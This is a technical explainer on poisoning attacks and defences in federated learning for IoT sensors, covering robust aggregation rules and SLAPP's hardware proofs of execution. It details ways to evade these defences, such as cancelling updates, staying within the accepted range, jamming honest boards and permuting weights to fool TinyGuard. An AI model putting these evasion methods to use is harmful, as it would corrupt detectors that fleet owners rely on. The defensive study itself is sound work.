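*Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security* provides an example with no attacker involved. Four simulated devices trained a detector on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. The shared model was 93.5% accurate but caught only 46.7% of the attacks. The table shows how 1,000 connections could produce almost exactly these figures:

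| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 47 | 53 |
| 900 normal connections | 12 | 888 |

The detector is right 935 times out of 1,000. If 100 of those 1,000 cases were attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 900 times. The study does not give the share of attacks in its test data, but the reported accuracy and recall are compatible only if that share was less than about 12%.

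The F1 score, which is meant to balance missed attacks against false alarms, was 84.1%. With a recall of 46.7%, the F1 score for attacks alone could be at most 63.7%, even with no false alarms, so the reported figure cannot be for attacks alone. An F1 score averaged over attacks and normal traffic can hide missed attacks, just as accuracy does.

The cause was unstable training. The devices had kept the same learning rate throughout, and attacks were much rarer than normal traffic in the training data. When the server gradually lowered the learning rate over the 80 rounds, recall doubled to 93.85%. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points, to 96.02%, which understates how much better the model became at detecting attacks.

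The backdoor in DÏoT was even harder to notice. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy only on normal traffic, where it stayed at 100% even though the model accepted all of the Mirai traffic. If 1% of the traffic in a mixed test were malicious, accuracy would still be 99%.

A server can check for backdoors by testing every new global model on recordings of known attacks before signing it. It should measure recall separately for each kind of attack, because a backdoor may affect only one. This test would have exposed the Mirai backdoor, but it cannot reveal a backdoor for malware missing from the recordings.

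An attack that lowers accuracy on everything can also go unnoticed if the owner does not know how accurate the model should be. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its owner may assume that the data allow no better. Keeping a small set of trusted test data on the server from the start at least makes a sudden drop visible.

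A drop in recall may mean that someone has poisoned the model, but a badly chosen learning rate can have the same effect. In either case, the server should hold back the new model until the owner has found the cause.

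## Filtering malicious updates in a network of radio-spectrum sensors

ElectroSense monitors use of the radio spectrum with a network of volunteers' sensors. Each sensor is a Raspberry Pi with a radio receiver that regularly sends measurements to a central service. Malware on a sensor can falsify these measurements, for example by adding noise or repeating old data. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks* (2022), Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues trained shared models to detect such malware. They then let some participants poison the models and tested whether the server could limit the damage.

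A server that can see individual updates doesn't have to average them. It can use robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits the effect of a minority of bad ones. (Under secure aggregation it sees only the sum, so most of these rules cannot work.)

### The sensors and the attacks

The team used a Pi 3 with 1 GB of memory and three Pi 4s with 2 or 4 GB, all far more powerful than a microcontroller. Every 50 seconds, each Pi recorded 75 measures of its own activity, such as memory and file-system use. The Pis ran two versions of the normal software for five days each and eight kinds of malware for four hours each.

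The team trained two models. The first, an anomaly detector, learned to reproduce normal behaviour and raised an alarm when it reproduced a sample badly. With about 4,500 weights (18 KB), it is small enough for many microcontrollers. The second, a classifier with about 18,000 weights, learned from labelled examples of normal behaviour and malware. Without attackers, the anomaly detector caught six of the eight kinds of malware every time but missed almost all samples of the other two.

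The 12 honest participants were simulated: the team divided the data from three of the Pis into four participants each. The attackers used three methods:

- **False examples.** They trained the anomaly detector on malware as if it were normal, or swapped the classifier's labels.
- **Model cancelling.** They sent the global model multiplied by a negative number, chosen to bring the average close to zero. With 12 honest participants and six attackers, that number is −2.
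- **Random weights.** They sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 3.

### Five rules for combining updates

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no weighted average can withstand even one attacker who knows the other updates. In the earlier example, nine devices send 0.1 and an attacker sends −2, which brings the average down to −0.11. The following rules limit an attacker's influence.

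**Median.** For each weight, the server sorts the values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two:

**g_k = median(u_1k, u_2k, …, u_nk)**

Here u_ik is device i's change to weight k. The median in the example is 0.1. If fewer than half the devices are malicious, the median lies within the range of the honest values.

**Trimmed mean.** The server discards the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it as:

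**g_k = (1 / ((1 − 2β)·n)) · Σ of the remaining values**

The server removes a share β of the values from each end, where β must be less than one half, so the rule tolerates a malicious share of up to β. Removing one value from each end of the example leaves eight values of 0.1.

**Krum.** The server gives each update a score based on its distance from its nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score:

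**s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ**

Here f is the number of attackers the server expects. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates up to three attackers among ten devices or eight among 20. It ignores distant updates because otherwise one attacker could send an extreme update to shift the centre, and another could send an update at the new centre.

**Norm clipping.** The server shrinks any update longer than a limit C to that length before averaging, just as a device does before it adds privacy noise. Each attacker can still move the average by up to C / n, so there is no fixed share of attackers at which clipping fails. Centred clipping, a variant, limits each update's distance from a reference, such as a running average of past updates. With a reference of 0.1 and a limit of 0.1, the attacker's −2 becomes 0 and the average is 0.09.

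**Sign majority vote.** Each device reports only whether a weight should go up or down, and the server moves the weight by a fixed step η in the direction with more votes:

**w_k ← w_k + η · sign(Σᵢ sign(u_ik))**

The vote tolerates almost half of the devices being malicious if the honest ones agree. But if the honest devices are split 60 to 40, attackers can reverse the result with slightly more than a sixth of the fleet.

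Voting suits LoRa because a vote takes one bit. Votes on 1,000 weights take 125 bytes, which fit in one packet at SF7, while a half-precision update needs ten. But every weight moves by the same amount, so training may need more rounds.

### What worked for the spectrum sensors

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues used the F1 score to compare plain averaging with the median and with trimmed means that removed one or two values from each end.

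| Model and attack | Malicious share | Plain averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector, false examples | 8% | Below 70% | Above 60% |
| Anomaly detector, false examples | 33% | Detector useless | Above 80% if the attackers were Pi 3s |
| Anomaly detector, model cancelling | 33% | Detector useless | Almost unaffected |
| Classifier, swapped labels | Up to 33% | Little affected | Poor, especially on the Pi 3 |
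| Classifier, model cancelling | 25% or more | Below 20% | Better, but still poor |

The median was the best choice for the anomaly detector and withstood random weights. No single rule was best for the classifier. The trimmed mean worked best against swapped labels, while removing two values from each end worked best against random weights.

The anomaly detector's alarm threshold was another weak point. Each participant also reported a threshold, and the server used the highest one that passed an outlier test. In the model-cancelling attack, the attackers reported thresholds between a million and a billion. If two of them report 200 million and 900 million, the larger value increases the standard deviation so much that the smaller one passes the test. With a threshold of 200 million, the detector never raises an alarm.

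A server therefore needs a robust rule for every number that devices report, including sample counts. In this system, participants also reported the smallest and largest value of each measurement, and the server used the extremes to put everyone's data on a common scale. One false maximum of a billion would scale all the real readings to almost zero, though the team did not test this attack.

### When an honest device looks malicious

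The team suggests that the median did badly with the classifier because it filtered out good weights from the Pi 3 participants. Those participants' data looked different from the Pi 4 data, and they were only four of the 12. Also, only three participants had examples of any one kind of malware.

The same thing could happen in the irrigation system. Suppose six boards in heavier soils each send 0.1 for a weight, while the board in sandy soil sends −0.3. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0.1, so the model never learns from the sandy board.

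In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly 55 Raspberry Pis generated random numbers. They trained a neural network with about 11,900 weights to recognise from these timings which of four Pi models a board was. They grouped the boards into five organisations, so the server combined five updates rather than 55. Some organisations had only one or two Pi models.

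One to three of the organisations then trained on false labels. Krum's accuracy was 68.96% in every test, however much of the data was false. It resisted the attack by always picking the same honest organisation's model, but this discarded everything the other organisations had learned. The chosen model recognised only two of the four types of Pi, probably the Pi 1 and Pi 3, which make up 38 of the 55 boards, or 69%.

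With one organisation completely poisoned, plain averaging scored 20–40% and the median about 90%. A rule called Zeno scored 90.7%. It ranks updates by how much they reduce the model's error on trusted data and averages the best ones. The model trained with Zeno could not recognise the five Pi 2 boards, which make up 9% of the total and account for almost all of the shortfall.

The median and Zeno did best overall, but both did much worse when more than half of the organisations were fully malicious. Zeno still stayed above 50%, because it can use trusted data to identify a good update even when most are bad.

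*Fixing by Mixing* gives a formula for how differences between honest devices weaken Krum. For a slightly modified version of the rule, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates:

**κ = 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f))**

With 20 devices, κ is 6.75 for two attackers and 18 for eight. Non-IID data increase the spread, which weakens the guarantee even if the number of attackers stays the same.

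One remedy is to make the updates more alike before applying the rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing defences, includes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. It also includes bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates. Bucketing 20 updates into pairs halves the random variation, but a single attacker can spoil a pair. Most of the ten pairs are therefore guaranteed to be clean only if there are at most four attackers, whereas without bucketing most of the 20 updates are clean with up to nine.

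The server could also compare each board only with others in the same kind of soil. This is fairer to the sandy board, but if no other board is in sandy soil, the server has nothing to compare it with.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

An attacker doesn't need to send an extreme value. Suppose six honest devices send 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so their mean and median are both 0.1. Four attackers each send 0, a value that an honest device also sent. The ten sorted values are:

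**0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2**

The median falls to 0.025, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The table compares this attack with the earlier attack of −2.

| Rule | Nine send 0.1, one sends −2 | Six honest values, four zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Trimmed mean, one removed at each end | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Krum, expecting three attackers | 0.1 | 0 |
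| Clipping to between −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Sign majority vote | Up | Up |

When four of the ten devices send zeros, plain averaging is more accurate than the median. Krum selects zero because the false values are so close to one another, though four attackers also exceed the number it is designed to tolerate among ten devices.

If the honest values vary more, the attackers can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the honest devices send −0.2, −0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which have a median of 0.075. Four attackers who each send −0.2 move the median to −0.125. Non-IID data therefore make robust aggregation more likely to reject honest devices and let attackers shift the aggregate further.

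Some damage is unavoidable even when all the honest data come from the same source. Yin and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of problems, no rule can reduce the error below roughly:

**(1 / √s) · (α + 1 / √n)**

Here n is the number of devices, α is the share that are malicious, and s is the number of samples per device. If 20 of 100 devices are malicious, the attackers' term is 0.2 and the statistical term is 0.1. Adding devices without changing the malicious share reduces only the statistical term, while collecting more samples per device reduces both.

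### Recent attacks and defences

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents an attack that adapts to the server's rule for accepting updates. The attackers look for an update near the limit of what the rule accepts, then reverse the signs of some of its values. Each false update does little harm, but the harm accumulates over many rounds. The team simulated 1,000 to 3,400 devices on an Intel Xeon machine for 2,000 rounds, with a tenth of the devices taking part in each round.

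The table gives the model's accuracy under this attack. The last column shows the worst result on photographs across the seven attacks the team tested.

| Rule | Handwritten digits | Clothing images | Small photographs | Photographs, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 68% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 62% | 76% | 16% | 16% |
| Trimmed mean | 31% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 86% | 87% | 54% | 10% |
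| SignGuard | 92% | 83% | 21% | 11% |
| FLAME | 98% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RoseAgg | 98% | 88% | 80% | 56% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low Krum scores, and SignGuard filters updates by their size and their mix of positive and negative values. FLAME combines filtering, clipping and noise, while RoseAgg defends against groups of colluding devices. FLAME and RoseAgg resisted the new attack well, but an older attack reduced FLAME's accuracy on photographs to 23%.

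Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, simulated 30 devices with non-IID data and also found that no single rule was best against every attack. Centred clipping failed completely against an attack designed around the running average it uses as a reference.

Their solution applies several rules in each round and keeps the result with the lowest error on 100 trusted examples. In tests on clothing images and photographs, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points on average across attacks, even when 30–50% of the devices were malicious. The team then designed an attack, TrapSetter, that looks for a poor model close to the one honest training would produce. With the same share of malicious devices, it reduced accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points more than other attacks did.

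*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) proposes a filter that needs less computation, for fleets with limited computing power. For each update, the server calculates a short fingerprint that includes the update's length, its average and how much each layer contributes. It then rejects updates whose fingerprints are far from the median. In a simulation with 50 devices, 20% of them malicious, average accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.7% with this filter, 95.9% with the trimmed mean and 75.8% with Krum.

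The paper wrongly claims that its fingerprints make it "mathematically impossible" for an attack to be both hidden and effective. Every number in the fingerprint stays the same if an attacker rearranges the values within a layer, so an attacker can take an honest update and move its largest values to wherever they do the most harm. The team's simulated attacker failed to find this trick, but that reflects the limits of its search method more than the strength of the defence.

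The detection results are also doubtful. Mahdavi and colleagues report a "detection precision" of about 0.80 for every fleet size and threshold they tried. Since 80% of the devices were honest, a filter that accepted every device would also be right 80% of the time. With extremely non-IID data, the model's accuracy fell to 30.6%.

### Missing updates

Agbemenu, Tchao and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of poisoning defences for connected devices in *A Systematic Review on the Practicality of Poisoning Defenses in Federated IoT Systems*, published in IEEE Access. They found a large gap between experiments and real networks. The experiments' unrealistic assumptions include uniform devices and perfect network conditions, according to a summary by DIPPER Lab, the research group behind the review.

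Blanchard and colleagues' model treats a missing update as a zero, which matters a great deal over LoRa. If four of ten updates are lost, the server ends up with the same four zeros as in the example above, even though no device is malicious. The server should leave missing updates out instead.

Leaving out boards whose updates don't arrive helps an attacker who can also jam the radio. Suppose six of 20 boards are malicious, which the median can tolerate. If the attacker jams eight of the 14 honest boards, the server receives six honest updates and six false ones, and the median's guarantee fails. The server should therefore wait for at least 13 updates before it changes the model, so that most of them are honest. The attacker can still stall training by jamming enough boards.

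### Combining updates on a microcontroller

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) calls robust aggregation for devices with limited resources an open problem, because most rules were designed for powerful central servers. A sensor fleet with an ordinary server avoids this problem. Twenty updates of 10,000 four-byte weights take 800 kB, and Krum needs about two million multiplications to compare every pair. Yue and colleagues measured 0.14 to 0.30 seconds for Krum with 30 devices, and 0.48 to 1.33 seconds for their combination of rules with trusted data.

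In a LoRa mesh, for example, a fleet without a server in range might need one of its microcontrollers to combine the updates. Memory is then the main limit. The table shows the working memory needed for the same 20 updates if they arrive one at a time.

| Rule | What the chip stores | RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sign majority vote | A one-byte counter per weight | 10 kB |
| Plain averaging | A running sum per weight | 40 kB |
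| Norm clipping | The running sums and one complete update | 80 kB |
| Trimmed mean, one removed at each end | A sum, a largest and a smallest value per weight | 120 kB |
| Median or Krum | All 20 updates | 800 kB |

To compute the trimmed mean, the chip should leave the largest and smallest values out of the sum from the start. If it added a huge false value and subtracted it at the end, rounding could erase the honest values.

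The chip can calculate the median in far less memory if it processes the model in slices. All 20 devices send their first 50 weights, which together take up 4 kB. The chip calculates the 50 medians, stores them and reuses the memory for the next 50 weights. After 200 slices, the new model is complete and takes up 40 kB, in RAM or in flash.

Slicing works because the median of one weight does not depend on any other weight. Krum, however, needs the distance between each pair of complete updates. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) makes the same distinction for models divided among several servers, where Krum needs extra communication between the servers and the median does not. A microcontroller could add up Krum's 190 distances slice by slice in 760 bytes, but the device whose update was selected would then have to send it again.

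Slicing adds almost no time over LoRa. One SF7 packet holds 50 four-byte weights, and at a 1% duty cycle each device takes just under two hours to send all 200 packets. However, the chip uses each slice before the rest of the update arrives, so each slice needs its own authentication tag rather than one tag for the whole update. Erasure coding also has to work within a slice, because mixing packets from different slices would force the chip to store them all.

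An external flash chip with a few megabytes of storage is simpler. The microcontroller saves complete updates as they arrive, checks their tags and then reads them back in slices. This also works for Krum and filters like TinyGuard, which must process all the updates before accepting any.

Neither method protects the fleet if an attacker captures the board that combines the updates, because the attacker can then send out any model. A fleet that can reach a server should therefore combine its updates there.

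## SLAPP: making each device prove how its update was computed

A server that filters updates by comparing them can mistake an honest board with unusual readings, such as the only one in sandy soil, for an attacker. The server could instead require each board to prove how it computed its update. An honest board can do this whatever its readings are, while a board running an attacker's software should fail. *SLAPP* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents such a system for microcontrollers and tests it on a real chip.

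### Two worlds on one chip

SLAPP relies on TrustZone-M, which divides a microcontroller into a secure world and a non-secure world. Both run on the same processor, but each has its own memory. The hardware checks every memory access and stops non-secure code from reading or changing anything in the secure world. Non-secure code can call secure functions only at fixed entry points, so malware cannot jump into the middle of one and skip a check.

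The ordinary firmware, including the radio software and the training code, runs in the non-secure world. SLAPP assumes that an attacker may take over all of it. The secure world holds a small trusted program, the board's signing key and a counter.

The simplest use of this arrangement is remote attestation. The server sends a fresh number, called a challenge. The trusted program hashes the firmware together with the challenge and signs the result, and the server compares the hash with one computed from its own copy of the firmware. This shows which firmware is in the flash but not that it ran, so a board could store the right training program and still send made-up weights.

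A proof of execution closes that gap. The trusted program hashes the firmware, turns off interrupts (signals that make the processor switch to another task), runs the function that the server asked for, and signs the output along with the hash and the challenge. With interrupts off, no other program can run before the output is signed, so the output must come from that function.

### A dataset the server never sees

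Earlier proofs of execution worked only for functions that take no outside input and keep no data between runs. They could cover reading a thermometer but not training, which needs the global model from the server and a dataset that the board has built up over days and that the server must not see.

SLAPP handles both, and its designers call the result a proof of stateful execution. Each run has seven steps:

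1. The server sends the name of a function F, its inputs I and a counter c, with a signature or tag.
2. The trusted program checks the signature and rejects the request unless c is higher than the last value it accepted.
3. It turns off interrupts and computes **h = H(firmware, F, I, c)**, where H is a hash function.
4. It starts F in the non-secure world. F passes the stored dataset to the trusted program, which compares the dataset's hash with the one it saved after the last approved run.
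5. F does its work and passes on the changed dataset, and the trusted program saves the new hash.
6. The trusted program signs the output O: **σ = Sign(key, H(h, O))**.
7. The server recomputes h from its own copy of the firmware and checks σ.

If the hashes in step 4 differ, the trusted program does not save a new hash or sign the output. This lets the server check, without access to the data, that nobody has altered the dataset.

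The dataset stays in non-secure memory, so malware can still change or delete it. SLAPP detects the damage but does not prevent it. In the protocol as printed, the damage is also permanent, because the trusted program saves a new hash only if the old dataset passes the check. Even a command to start again with an empty dataset fails, so a working system needs an exception for that command.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also suggest a version that stores no hash in the secure world. The trusted program computes a tag over the dataset, and the non-secure world stores both. They call this equally secure, but malware could keep an old dataset with its old tag and restore the pair later, which would discard everything the board had recorded since. To prevent this, the tag would have to include a run counter stored in the secure world.

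### Set-up, collect and train

Federated learning with SLAPP uses three kinds of run, each with its own proof:

| Run | What the board does | What the proof prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Empties the dataset | Starting with invented readings |
| Collect | Reads the sensor once and stores the value | Inserting, changing or deleting readings |
| Train | Trains on the stored readings with the server's weights and settings | Made-up weights, skipped epochs or an altered update |

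In the training run, the server supplies the global weights W, the learning rate α and the number of epochs. The board applies W ← W − α · ∇(W; D) once per epoch, where D is the dataset, and returns the new weights. The server's request also fixes the number of readings, so a board cannot inflate its sample count.

The server has to check the proof of every reading as well as the proof of training, because the trusted program has no reference for the correct firmware. Malware could install an altered sensor function, use it to store one false value, and restore the original before training. Only the firmware hash in that reading's proof would reveal the swap.

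Malware can still bias the dataset by choosing which readings to allow. For example, a board that answers requests only after rain will collect genuine readings, but only of wet soil. The server should therefore set a time limit for each reply and exclude boards with many missing readings.

The trusted program stays the same whatever function it runs. The team also used it on a smart meter that adds privacy noise to its readings before reporting them, so the server could check that the meter had added the noise correctly. The same approach should work for secure aggregation, though the team didn't test this. If the training function masked the weights before returning them, the server could verify the update without seeing the actual weights, and the board would need far less memory than for a zero-knowledge proof.

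### What a proof costs

The test board had an STM32L552 chip with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor, 256 KB of RAM and 512 KB of flash. A serial cable connected it to a PC that acted as the server. The model forecast a household's electricity use one hour ahead. It was an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence step by step) with a single layer of 8 neurons, and it trained for five epochs on 120 hourly readings.

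These are the times in milliseconds with a symmetric key:

| Stage | Set-up | Collect one reading | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server creates the request | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Board checks the request and hashes its firmware | 652 | 654 | 651 |
| Board runs the function | 8 | 8 | 3,067 |
| Board signs the result | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Server checks the proof | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 682 | 682 | 3,756 |

Training with a proof took 3.76 seconds, including 0.65 seconds to check the request and hash 256 KB of program memory. The 120 readings took longer in total because each one repeats the hash for only 8 milliseconds of work. Set-up, readings and training add up to 86 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds without proofs.

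Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes report overheads that look much smaller. One is about 1% or less, but it is measured against a system that also hashes the firmware and signs the result. Another is about 3%, but it covers only training, in a session of about 23 seconds.

Run time also depends on the type of signature. A simple function that adds up sensor readings took 0.67 seconds to run with a symmetric key, about 1 second with ECDSA and about 20 seconds with the quantum-resistant SPHINCS+. A SPHINCS+ signature is also 17 KB, so sending one with a single hourly reading would take about 26 hours at SF12.

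The obvious alternative is to run the training inside the secure world. This takes about the same time but needs much more trusted code:

| | SLAPP | Training in the secure world |
|---|---|---|
| Flash for trusted code | 17.4 KB | 71.3 KB |
| RAM in the secure world | 4.7 KB | 32.0 KB |

A bug in the training code could then expose the signing key, and every change to the training function would mean replacing trusted code.

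The team did not measure energy use. If the chip draws about 30 milliwatts at full speed, the hashing uses about 20 millijoules per reading, or about half a joule a day for hourly readings.

### One request for every reading

Over LoRa, the messages would be a far greater burden than the hashing. A request with a 32-byte tag takes about 40 bytes. With a 1% duty cycle, a gateway can send an hourly request to about 350 boards at SF7 but only 14 at SF12. Each reply takes 2.3 seconds of airtime at SF12 and about 2.2 joules on the LoRa board measured earlier. At 24 replies a day, the proofs alone would drain two AA cells in about 15 months.

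Class A adds another difficulty because the next request may arrive in the listening window after the last reply. The untrusted firmware then holds the request for an hour and can use it at any point in that time.

A better design for LoRa would let one request authorise a whole day of readings. The trusted program would take the readings at fixed times and combine the 24 proofs into one tag. This requires a timer that only the secure world controls, which many of these chips can provide.

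### Three seconds without interrupts

SLAPP blocks interrupts for the whole run, so training leaves the board unresponsive to anything else for more than three seconds. A LoRaWAN board that started training right after a transmission would miss the server's reply.

The board's clock also falls behind. Many small operating systems keep time by counting regular interrupts, called ticks, and the chip can remember only one tick that it could not deliver. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, give the number of lost ticks as:

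**lost = max(0, ⌊(φ + A) / T⌋ − 1)**

A is how long interrupts are off, T is the interval between ticks, and φ is the time since the last tick. With a tick every millisecond, a 650-millisecond run loses 649 ticks. If readings are hourly, the clock would fall about 16 seconds behind each day, and the board could soon miss the start of a scheduled model broadcast.

To fix this, the trusted program counts the ticks and corrects the operating system's clock. On real Cortex-M33 chips, this kept the clock accurate to within one tick. The correction cannot make up for work the board should have done during the pause, which matters if the board also controls a pump.

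The team's tests also suggest that SLAPP's hashing could be faster. The operating system attested 256 KB of flash in 202 to 238 milliseconds, about a third of the time SLAPP takes.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes PEARTS, a system that leaves interrupts on. Whenever another task runs, the trusted program locks the memory of the function whose execution is being proved. It records how long each interruption lasts and any attempt to access that memory. Eight test programs ran 10.6% to 19.8% slower with PEARTS on the same type of chip as SLAPP's.

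PEARTS would need changes before it could handle training. Its log seems to grow by at least 20 bytes per interruption, so three seconds of training with a thousand interruptions a second would produce at least 60 KB, but PEARTS reserves only 2.4 KB for it. The PEARTS paper suggests that the trusted program could check the log itself and report only whether the interruptions were acceptable.

PEARTS also defends against an attack through direct memory access (DMA), which the SLAPP paper does not discuss. Many chips have a DMA circuit that copies data into memory without using the processor, so turning off interrupts does not stop it. Malware could set up a transfer in advance that overwrites the readings just after the trusted program has approved them. PEARTS takes control of DMA away from the non-secure world during a proof, and SLAPP should do the same.

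### The claim of perfect detection

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes claim "100% true positive and true negative rates" in telling poisoned data from authentic data, even against attackers who know how SLAPP works. They simulated six attacks, four on the smart meter with privacy noise and two on federated learning, and SLAPP detected them all. Six attacks are too few to establish a detection rate, so the claim rests on SLAPP's design and holds only if the design's assumptions are true.

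An honest board can fail the check, for example because it missed a firmware update and its hash no longer matches the server's copy, or because its battery died during a run. The server should leave out an update that has no proof, but shouldn't treat the missing proof as evidence of an attack.

SLAPP also assumes that the training function has no exploitable bugs. A memory bug like the one in FatFs could let an attacker divert the function while it runs. Nothing in flash would change, so the hash would still match. The assumption is more reasonable for training code than for networking code, because the training function handles only signed inputs, checked data and sensor readings.

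Control-flow attestation doesn't need this assumption because it records the path a program takes through its code. *ENOLA* (2025) does this on microcontrollers. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which applies the idea to federated learning but runs on a Raspberry Pi 5 rather than a microcontroller.

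### How Sentinel compares

Sentinel adds recording instructions to the training code. A recorder protected by the version of TrustZone for larger processors logs jumps, calls and returns, as well as how the program uses key variables, including the training data, weights and gradients. After training, the device signs the log together with the update and the server's challenge. The server compares the log with the path that correct training would take, and rejects the update if, for example, the weights changed outside a normal training step.

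In simulations with 100 devices, backdoor attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against Krum and never against Sentinel. The comparison favors Sentinel because the attacks were designed to beat Krum and interfered with how the program ran during training, which is what Sentinel records.

| | SLAPP | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | 110 MHz microcontroller, 256 KB of RAM | Raspberry Pi 5 |
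| Memory used in training | About 37 KB | 0.6 to 1.5 GB |
| Replaced training program | Detects it | Detects it |
| Bug exploited during training | Assumes there are none | Detects a diverted program |
| Origin of the training data | Proves that the sensor function stored each reading | No proof |
| Evidence sent after training | 32-byte tag | 1.9 to 119 KB |
| Added time | About 0.65 s per run | About 9% to 20% |

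Larger Sentinel models cannot be used over LoRa because the evidence alone would take too long to send. A 119 KB log, which covers only one epoch on 256 samples, would take about 5.5 hours at SF7. The smallest log, for 64 samples, would take about 5 minutes.

Sentinel relies on the privileged system software that enforces the recording, whereas SLAPP treats everything outside the secure world as hostile. This makes SLAPP the better fit for a sensor fleet, as long as the training function is short enough to check carefully for bugs.

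### Attacks on the secure world

Anyone who extracts a board's signing key can use a PC to produce valid proofs for any update. SLAPP's threat model excludes physical attacks, but they are possible. *SoK* (2024), a review of Cortex-M security, describes µ-Glitch, which uses several precisely timed voltage disturbances to bypass TrustZone-M and leak secrets. Another attack, UnTrustZone, extracted AES keys and firmware from several protected chips. Giving each board its own key again limits the damage to one board.

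Some attacks need only malware. *Hand Me Your Secret MCU* (Black Hat, 2023) presents BUSted, which exploits the memory connection shared by the processor and the DMA circuit. Malware in the non-secure world measures small delays on that connection to learn what secure code is doing. STMicroelectronics, which makes SLAPP's test chip, does not claim protection against this type of attack, but notes that it works only on programs whose path or memory accesses depend on a secret. The trusted program should therefore use cryptographic code that takes the same steps whatever the key.

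*M-Step* provides a tool for pausing secure code after single instructions, which makes such measurements more precise. The tool depends on timer interrupts, which SLAPP turns off before signing. But SLAPP checks the server's request while interrupts are still on, and this check uses a secret if the key is symmetric. Turning interrupts off before this check would be a simple precaution.

Mistakes in setting up the chip may be a more common problem. *SMARM+* (2026) cites studies in which poor configuration and weak key storage led to practical attacks despite the hardware protection.

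### Chips without TrustZone-M

TrustZone-M is available only on newer ARM processors such as the Cortex-M23 and Cortex-M33. The first federated experiments on microcontrollers ran on the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, the STM32F722ZE and the ESP32. All three lack TrustZone-M, so their owners cannot add SLAPP through a firmware update.

Software-only attestation works on such chips but is much weaker. In a typical scheme, the server measures how long a board takes to hash its own memory, assuming that malware needs extra time to hide itself. Unpredictable radio delays can easily mask that extra time. *ASAP* (2022) produces proofs of execution on some of the simplest microcontrollers, but it requires a small extra circuit that only a chip manufacturer can add.

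A weak board could also delegate its training to a gateway or cloud server, but that machine would then have to prove that it did the training. *SoK* (2026), a review of delegated training, lists several systems that do not verify this.

### When the sensor is fed false inputs

No proof of execution can reveal that someone has watered a moisture sensor, warmed a thermometer or covered a light sensor, because the board correctly records the misleading value and trains on it.

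SLAPP's proof covers data only from the point where they enter the chip. Its smart-meter prototype received readings from a separate metering module. Someone could replace that module with a cheap microcontroller that sends invented readings in the same format, and the proof would still be valid.

SLAPP would also have certified every update in the attack on DÏoT, because DÏoT's gateways trained correctly on poisoned traffic. The claim of perfect detection therefore covers tampering with software and stored data, but not poisoning in general.

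Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes put physical manipulation outside SLAPP's scope and recommend combining SLAPP with robust aggregation. SLAPP's proofs stop malware on a board from getting a false update accepted, so an attacker has to tamper with sensors one at a time. Robust aggregation requires most updates to be honest, which is much more likely when the attacker has to do this to boards scattered across fields.

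The training function can also check whether readings are plausible. It could compare two moisture probes a few metres apart, or skip readings that show a sudden rise in moisture on a day without rain. Without seeing the readings, the server could verify that the board had made these checks, and the attacker would have to fool several sensors at once.
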